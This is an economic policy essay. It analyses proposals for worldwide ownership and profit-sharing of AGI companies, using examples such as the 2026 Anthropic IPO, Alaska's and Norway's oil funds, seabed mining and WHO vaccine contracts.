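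Since a government can break such promises, Bostrom suggests several safeguards. The company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval signals. If a shutdown required two thirds of them to stop sending approval, no single government could cause one, unlike with MacAskill's switches.

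Shareholders are another safeguard against seizure. Multinationals that build in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-owners, because those families will then defend the project. American politicians and executives who owned part of an AGI company would have a similar reason to defend it.

### Comparison with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom claims that worldwide private shareholding in AI companies has several advantages over a project run by one government, like the Manhattan Project, or by several, like CERN and Intelsat. Each advantage depends on a premise that could be false.

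| Claimed advantage | Compared with | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| More people can own part of AGI | Manhattan Project | They have savings, and the host lets them buy |
| Rivals have less reason to race | Manhattan Project | Profits make up for depending on another country's AI |
| Work can start at once | CERN and Intelsat | AGI will arrive before governments could agree on a treaty |
| Secrets are safer | CERN | A company keeps out spies better than an international staff would |
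| Governments don't have to find the money | All three | Investors keep paying |
| Owners protect the project from seizure | Intelsat | Private shareholders influence the host more than allied governments do |

Bostrom compares inclusiveness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8% of humanity. World share ownership is slightly less unequal, probably scoring 0.90–0.92.

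Bostrom's model of worldwide shareholding includes more people than the American project, but it also gives more to the very richest. The 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would probably own at least half of the shares under his model, compared with about 24% of the American project.

Bostrom accepts that the United States might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, and that China would therefore keep building its own. He argues only that owning shares might make China race a little less urgently. But a 20% stake in Anthropic would have cost China $300 billion at the listing price, and China would still have needed American permission to use the models.

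The case for private shareholding is strongest if AGI is only a few years away. An organisation like Intelsat takes years to negotiate, whereas AI companies, stock exchanges and courts already exist. If AGI is 20 years away, governments have time to negotiate, and Bostrom would allow them to add a treaty later.

Very fast progress would also be a problem for Bostrom's model, because ordinary regulation would be too slow. He suggests placing officials inside the company or turning it into a partnership with the state. Either would improve oversight, but investors could count less on the company's independence as the government became more closely involved.

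He also accepts that an intergovernmental project might look more legitimate, and that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of one.

### Who can buy in late 2026

When Bostrom wrote, the public could buy shares in Google and Meta but not in OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed, with Anthropic starting to trade on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its offering raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks had an option to sell, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including the investment arm of Taiwan's TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares that carry almost no votes.

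Many eligible investors got no shares at the offer price of $83. 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) reports that individuals received about 15% of the offering. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got nothing, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). The banks strongly favoured American investors, and most Europeans received no shares.

Institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong could not apply for shares in Anthropic's IPO. Коммерсантъ's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that several banks refused their orders because of American arms-trade rules, and that banks had also excluded them from SpaceX's $86.2 billion listing. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's proposal, which relies on share ownership to make rivals less hostile.

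Other foreign states have found it easier to invest. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Singapore's GIC and Qatar's sovereign fund were among Anthropic's investors in September 2025. A US government committee reviews foreign investments and can block a controlling stake, or sometimes a large minority one. It would have little interest in a few shares bought on Nasdaq, but it could easily object to one country holding a 20% stake.

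OpenAI has been slower to list. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected OpenAI to publish its listing document before Anthropic set a price. In mid-November, wealthy Asian investors were still seeking indirect stakes in OpenAI through private funds, according to Thailand Business News' *Anthropic IPO Sparks Asian Secondary-Market Rush* (2026). People without access to such funds can buy shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, but most of that investment is in Microsoft's other businesses.

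### Buying shares compared with receiving them free

Suppose the leading AI companies are worth $8.3 trillion, and they offer the world a tenth of their shares. That tenth is worth $830 billion, or $100 for each person alive. The companies could sell these shares at the market price or give everyone an equal number.

If they sell, people who already own a lot of shares will probably buy most of those sold. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, according to Bostrom. The table applies that figure to the whole world and shows the gain or loss per person.

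| Later share price | Richest 1%, buying | Other 99%, buying (average) | Maize farmer, no savings | Everyone, with free shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | +$10,800 | +$93 | $0 | +$300 |
| Stays the same | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$100 |
| Falls by 60% | −$3,240 | −$28 | $0 | +$40 |

Private investors who buy shares at the market price, like a government that does the same, gain only if AI does better than investors already expect. Anthropic earned $974 million in operating income in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing was about 385 times that income annualized, so investors were already counting on enormous growth.

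The first day of trading showed how much the purchase price matters. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at about $97. Someone who received a share at the offer price had gained about $14 by the close, while someone who bought at the opening had lost about the same amount.

Early investors did far better than either. One reader in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper recalls turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. The company's value then rose about 1,500-fold before the public could buy shares directly, though early investors gained less than that because later share sales diluted their stakes.

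People have a good reason to buy AI shares even at a fair price, because the shares would probably do well if AI took people's jobs and so could work as insurance against losing work to AI. A translator with $20,000 in savings could use them this way, but the farmer could not.

Bostrom replies that poor people would have even less influence if one country or a private company owned AGI. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. In the farmer's country of 20 million people, buying everyone $100 of shares would cost $2 billion. If the price fell by 60%, the country would lose $1.2 billion that it could have spent on clinics. His reply is also weaker against MacAskill's plan, under which the country would receive $405 million from a $1 trillion payout without investing anything.

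Free shares would solve the farmer's problem, but existing shareholders would pay for them, and the companies would give up $830 billion they could have raised for data centres. Bostrom, who doesn't propose giving shares to everyone, considers the argument that AGI could create so much wealth that one slightly generous owner could make everybody rich by giving away 0.1% of it, but he warns that the argument rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

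### What small shareholders control

Bostrom wants shareholders around the world to have some influence over AGI. At Anthropic they have very little, because the founders can win any general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' special share disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

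Bostrom's example would allow even more concentrated control. If founders owned 1% of a company through shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would hold 91% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model doesn't require it.

Many people also own shares through funds, which usually vote on their behalf. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to citizens choosing representatives. But citizens have equal votes, whereas investors who dislike a fund manager can only move their money elsewhere, and moving $100 has much less effect than moving $100 million.

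Another reader worried that insiders could build an AI that served them at other shareholders' expense. Bostrom replied that government officials can abuse their positions too, and that his model at least requires both the company and the host government to approve a dangerous step. In a government project, only the government would have to approve. Requiring both approvals adds much less protection if the company's leaders and the president want the same thing.

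The reader who had turned down Anthropic objected that founders and early investors would receive enormous rewards for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth from people who followed the rules of the time. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion.

### What the United States could still take

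The United States taxes a company's profits at 21% and normally takes 30% of dividends paid to people in countries without a tax treaty. If a company earned $100 for such a shareholder and paid out everything left after profit tax, the shareholder would receive $55.30. Bostrom accepts that an organisation like Intelsat might get foreign members a better deal.

He considers property rights a stronger protection than treaties. During the Second World War, the United States promised to keep cooperating with Britain on atomic energy afterwards. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. A later act of Congress can also override a treaty, but not the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, which foreigners can also enforce in American courts.

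One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty shows how slowly this protection can work. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million under the same constitutional rule that would protect AI shareholders. The shareholders would probably not have to wait as long, but even five years could be too long if AGI had changed the balance of power by then.

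The government could also treat foreign owners differently from Americans. Emergency laws let a president freeze foreign assets, as the United States did with those of Russia's central bank in 2022. Wealthy Americans would have good reason to oppose seizing a whole company, but much less reason to oppose freezing only Chinese shareholders' stakes.

A government can cause investors large losses without taking any of their shares. 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic IPO丨招股書:政府態度或損害客戶關係* lists the conflicts with the US government that Anthropic disclosed to investors. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Courts rarely treat lost sales as property the government has to pay for.

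American investors would face the same problem with a Chinese AGI company. When a reader pointed out that property rights are weaker in China, Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would count as Open Global Investment only if foreigners had reasonably reliable protection. An American deciding whether to buy the shares would still have to judge how a Chinese court would treat a foreigner who sued the state.

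## What earlier sharing schemes show about enforcement

Someone who promises part of an unlikely fortune gives up little at first, but has a strong reason to break the promise if the fortune arrives. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has a 1% chance of making $1 trillion and promises a tenth of it to the public. On average, the promise costs $1 billion. If the promise earns Larkfield $3 billion in goodwill today, the company comes out $2 billion ahead on average.

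When the fortune arrives, Larkfield has already enjoyed the goodwill, and keeping its word would cost $100 billion. If breaking the promise costs $30 billion in penalties and lost customers, Larkfield saves $70 billion by breaking it. People who expect this won't give the company $3 billion of goodwill in the first place, so Larkfield itself would gain from making its promise binding now, for example by giving a tenth of its shares to an independent trustee.

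A government's promise to share money is harder to enforce because the legislature can usually change the law people would rely on to claim it. Four older schemes, for oil, seabed minerals and vaccines, show how promises to share have fared. They differ in who held the asset, who could enforce the duty to share, when that duty began and who could change the terms, which together determine whether a sharing arrangement is enforceable.

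### Alaska's savings and Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals goes into a Permanent Fund. The state must invest that money and can't spend it without another amendment, as the Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the investment earnings.

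The legislature decided in 1980 to pay adults $50 for every year they had lived in the state since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down for treating newer residents unequally, and in June 1982 Alaska made its first equal payments, of $1,000 each (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*). A formula in state law then set the total:

dividends = 50% × 21% × the fund's net income over the last five years

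That comes to 52.5% of an average year's income, which the state divides equally among eligible residents. The table gives the payment per person in dollars, with the last digit of the year across the top. The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
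| 1980s | – | – | 1,000 | 386 | 331 | 404 | 556 | 708 | 827 | 873 |
| 1990s | 953 | 931 | 916 | 949 | 984 | 990 | 1,131 | 1,297 | 1,541 | 1,770 |
| 2000s | 1,964 | 1,850 | 1,541 | 1,108 | 920 | 846 | 1,107 | 1,654 | 2,069 | 1,305 |
| 2010s | 1,281 | 1,174 | 878 | 900 | 1,884 | 2,072 | 1,022 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 1,606 |
| 2020s | 992 | 1,114 | 3,284 | 1,312 | 1,702 | 1,000 | 1,200 | | | |

Three of the recent payments include extra money for energy costs: about $650 in 2022 (according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*), $298 in 2024 and $200 in 2026.

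The formula set the payment for more than thirty years. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the state permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, so that a governor could not veto the transfer.

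They lost. Alaska's constitution bans setting aside state revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the income the fund earns. The dividend therefore has to "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

Alaska's oil fund dividend has competed badly with other state spending. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for its budget, and politicians now choose the size of the dividend. *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) reports that the old formula would have paid each resident about $3,800 in 2025. Residents got $1,000, which *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) describes as the lowest payment ever after inflation.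 One family of three in Fairbanks, which would have received about $11,400 under the formula, spent most of its $3,000 on a single delivery of heating oil.

Alaska law caps the yearly withdrawal at 5% of the fund's average value, which allowed $3.8 billion in the 2026 budget year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The 2025 dividend used about 16% of that, and the rest was available for schools and other services.

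Lawmakers had a real reason to break with the formula. *Dunleavy's budget has a $3,650 PFD. The House's is $0* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that a full dividend for 2026 would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion in a budget of roughly $14 billion, while paying nothing would have left a surplus of about $800 million. But Alaska has no personal income tax, so cutting the dividend works like charging every resident the same amount, whatever their income. Governor Mike Dunleavy has proposed the formula amount in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature has rejected it every time.

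The savings have held up much better than the dividend. The fund was worth about $83 billion in 2025. Supporters of the dividend had hoped that yearly payments would give residents a reason to protect the fund, and that may well have helped. Residents' stake in the payments also seems to keep politicians from eliminating them, though politicians have cut them by almost three quarters.

### Norway's spending rule

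Norway collects far more of its oil wealth than Alaska puts into its fund. Oil companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax, plus a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, which makes the combined rate:

0.22 + 0.718 × (1 − 0.22) = 78%

The state also owns 67% of the oil company Equinor and direct stakes in many oil and gas fields, paying a share of each field's costs and receiving the same share of its income. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* puts the state's expected income from petroleum in 2026 at 521 billion kroner, very roughly $50 billion. About 42% comes from the direct stakes and Equinor's dividends, and nearly all the rest comes from taxes.

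By law, all of that goes into an investment fund, and only parliament can move money out (Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*). Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. They first assumed 4% a year and lowered that to 3% in 2017. The proposed 2027 budget would withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is more than $10,000 per resident, but the money funds more than a quarter of the state's budget instead of being paid out to residents.

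The spending rule is a guideline from a government white paper, so a citizen could not sue a minister who ignored it. Yet finance ministers from five parties, from the Socialist Left to the right-wing Progress Party, have followed it. In *Handlingsregelen 25 år*, Skjæveland (2026) recalls that one of them, Kristin Halvorsen, told her officials she could not promise to love the rule but would obey it. A Progress Party minister carried out the cut from 4% to 3%, which reduced what the government could spend by tens of billions of kroner. Skjæveland led the group that drafted the rule, so he has reason to favor it, but the budget figures support his account.

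He credits the rule's simplicity for much of this. Politicians could explain it to voters as cutting only as much timber as the forest grew each year. The main parties also worked to persuade doubters, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Case Study*, and the Progress Party became more moderate about the fund after it entered government in 2013.

The timing may have mattered even more. When parliament created the fund in 1990, Norway's public finances were in trouble and official projections showed that the fund would never receive any money. Skjæveland suggests that this let the drafters work in peace, since nobody was competing for the money. They required the fund to invest only abroad and made it part of the ordinary budget, so that it could not become a second budget for favoured projects. Setting these rules before any money arrived is close to the *ex ante* commitment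 that supporters of the windfall clause want.

Norwegian politicians have tried many ways around the spending rule. Some wanted to exempt public investment or spending abroad. Others tried to record the replacement of a lost warship as a loan, or to spend oil money before it reached the fund. Parliament later closed one gap by forbidding the state to borrow for its budget while the fund still has money.

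Restraint has also been fairly easy for Norway. The fund is nearly three times as large as officials predicted in 2001, so governments could obey the rule and still spend more almost every year. Norway showed less restraint before 2001. In the late 1970s it spent its oil income before earning it, and for the next twenty years it spent the income roughly as it came in. A long fall in share prices would be a harder test, since the budget now depends on the fund far more than it used to.

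### Minerals on the deep seabed

Alaska and Norway each made rules for their own territory. No government controlled the ocean floor beyond national limits when the UN General Assembly declared it the common heritage of mankind in 1970. Parts of that floor are covered with lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, added demanding duties to this declaration. A new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, would license all mining. Each applicant would propose two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy the necessary equipment and know-how on the open market, the applicant would have to supply it with theirs on fair commercial terms. Once mining began, the applicant would pay the Authority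 either 5% of the value of the metals, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower charge plus part of its profits, with a top rate of 70%.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, even though no company had yet mined anything commercially and, by the reasoning in the Larkfield example, the promise should have been easy to make. These countries had companies that might do the mining, so unlike the Norwegian politicians of 1990, they already knew whether they would gain or lose from the agreement.

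Governments rewrote the terms in 1994, months before the convention took effect, to bring the rich countries in. The new agreement removed the compulsory transfer of technology and replaced the table of payments with a requirement only that payments be fair and similar to those for mining on land. Rich countries no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and groups of countries with large investments or high demand for the metals gained the power to block decisions. The duty to offer a second area remained. The agreement also reserved a council seat for the United States, which still hasn't joined.

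In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had explored the Pacific floor under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, applied within days. In January 2026 the US government simplified applications by combining the exploration and mining stages. At the start of that year the Authority had still not agreed its own rules for commercial mining, including the royalty rate, so it had no mining revenue to share.

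The International Seabed Authority can't guard rocks four kilometres under water. It can cancel a company's exploration contracts, and its roughly 170 members can refuse to buy metal from those rocks. Neither threat is enough to stop a company with an American licence and American customers.

### Influenza vaccines and COVAX

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011.

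The framework relies on binding contracts, although it is not a treaty. A vaccine maker that wants samples from WHO's network of laboratories has to sign one and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO and reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, with some room to negotiate the figures. The percentages apply to doses as they are produced. If a company has promised 10% and makes 100 million doses a month, WHO is due 10 million in the first month, even if richer customers don't yet have enough. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year between them, so they get used to paying long before a pandemic.

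Nobody had such contracts for COVID-19, because the framework covers only influenza. WHO and its partners set up COVAX in 2020, after the emergency had begun, to buy vaccines for the whole world. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and shipped a little over 900 million. Rich countries had ordered earlier and with more cash. COVAX had also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses, many of them after the worst waves had passed.

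This comparison favours advance contracts, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested them. They bind companies, not the governments of the countries where the factories are, so an export ban could stop deliveries, as India's did. Laboratories can also increasingly make a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence, and a company that doesn't need a physical sample has less reason to sign.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. In 2026, governments were still negotiating the annex that will contain the details. Countries can't ratify the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60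 countries ratify it, so it doesn't yet oblige any company to share. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026.

### What the lasting schemes had in common

The table separates Alaska's savings from its dividend, because their histories are so different.

| Scheme | Who held the asset | Who could enforce | When payment began | Who changed the terms |
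|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's savings | A state fund | Courts | At once | Nobody, without a public vote |
| Alaska's dividend | The same fund | Nobody, after 2017 | 1982 | The governor, then the legislature |
| Norway's fund | A state fund | Parliament and voters | When oil income exceeded the budget's needs | Parliament, by broad agreement |
| Seabed minerals | Nobody | Member states, weakly | Only once mining starts | Rich countries, in 1994 |
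| Influenza contracts | WHO's laboratories hold the samples | WHO, through arbitration | Small yearly payments now, vaccines in a pandemic | WHO and the company together |
| COVAX | Manufacturers | COVAX, as one customer among many | During the emergency | Exporting governments, in practice |

In the sharing schemes that have lasted for decades, a public body had the money before anyone argued about how to share it. Oil companies paid as they produced, so the state did not have to wait for one large payment at the end. The seabed miners and vaccine makers, by contrast, still held what was valuable when the time came to share.

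Legal strength only partly explains which rules lasted. Alaska's formula failed even though it was in a statute, while Norway's rule lasted even though it was only in a white paper. Norwegian governments could obey their rule and still raise spending, whereas Alaska's lawmakers had to cut the dividend, cut other services or introduce an unpopular tax. Rules seem to last longer when the people who could abolish them would gain little from doing so. Alaska's savings show that constitutional protection helped when lawmakers were tempted to spend the money, but only for the part of the savings that the constitution named.

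Under S. 4825, the Senate bill that would take a half stake in large AI companies, payments would depend on a vote, as Alaska's dividend does. Unlike Alaska's fund, the shares would have no constitutional protection, so a later Congress could sell them and spend the proceeds. People counting on $1,000 a year from such a fund could receive less than they expect, as Alaskans did after 2016.

These cases are too few to be conclusive. Norway also had capable officials, strong courts and a modern economy before it had oil. Skjæveland notes that other oil states often put their funds into domestic projects, which don't get the scrutiny of a normal budget.

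### Why AI is harder to hold than oil

An oil company that dislikes Norway's 78% tax can leave, but the oil stays, and another company can apply to drill. The state can therefore take most of the profit and still find someone willing to do the work. An AI company that leaves can take its best researchers and a copy of its model weights, so the government has to let it keep at least as much as it could earn elsewhere.

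Suppose Larkfield makes a profit of $15 billion at home. Abroad it would make only $12 billion, because some staff would refuse to move and new data centres would take time to build. If the other country taxes profits at 15%, Larkfield is better off staying as long as the tax rate at home, *t*, is below the point where:

$15 billion × (1 − *t*) = $12 billion × (1 − 0.15)

That gives a limit of 32%. If the other country raised its own rate to 25%, the limit at home would rise to 40%. A government that wants a large part of AI's profits therefore needs either agreement with other countries or some way to make leaving more expensive. The United States can make leaving more expensive by restricting exports of advanced chips and model weights, and by taxing sales to American customers wherever the seller is based.

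A data centre, like an oil platform, is hard to move, which gives a state some hold over a company that has spent billions on one. But the chips inside soon lose most of their value, so this hold weakens unless the company keeps building in the same place. Norway has produced oil for half a century and sold only about half of what it expects to recover, so it could make mistakes until 2001 and still save a fortune. A state might have less time to correct mistakes with AI, because a leading model may stay ahead of its rivals for only months.

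Governments know where the oil is, but they don't know which AI company will earn the most, which is a reason to tax the whole industry rather than take a stake in one firm. Norway used both taxes and ownership for its oil, and its direct stakes show that a state can ask for a larger return if it also pays its share of the costs.

The influenza framework may be the better model for AI, because WHO didn't own the vaccines either. It had samples that the companies needed and made sharing a condition of receiving them. Governments could set the same condition for the permits and protection from spies that frontier developers need. Intelsat's partners had similar leverage over the United States through their ground stations. Governments will have much less to bargain with if they wait until a developer is running its data centres and making a profit.
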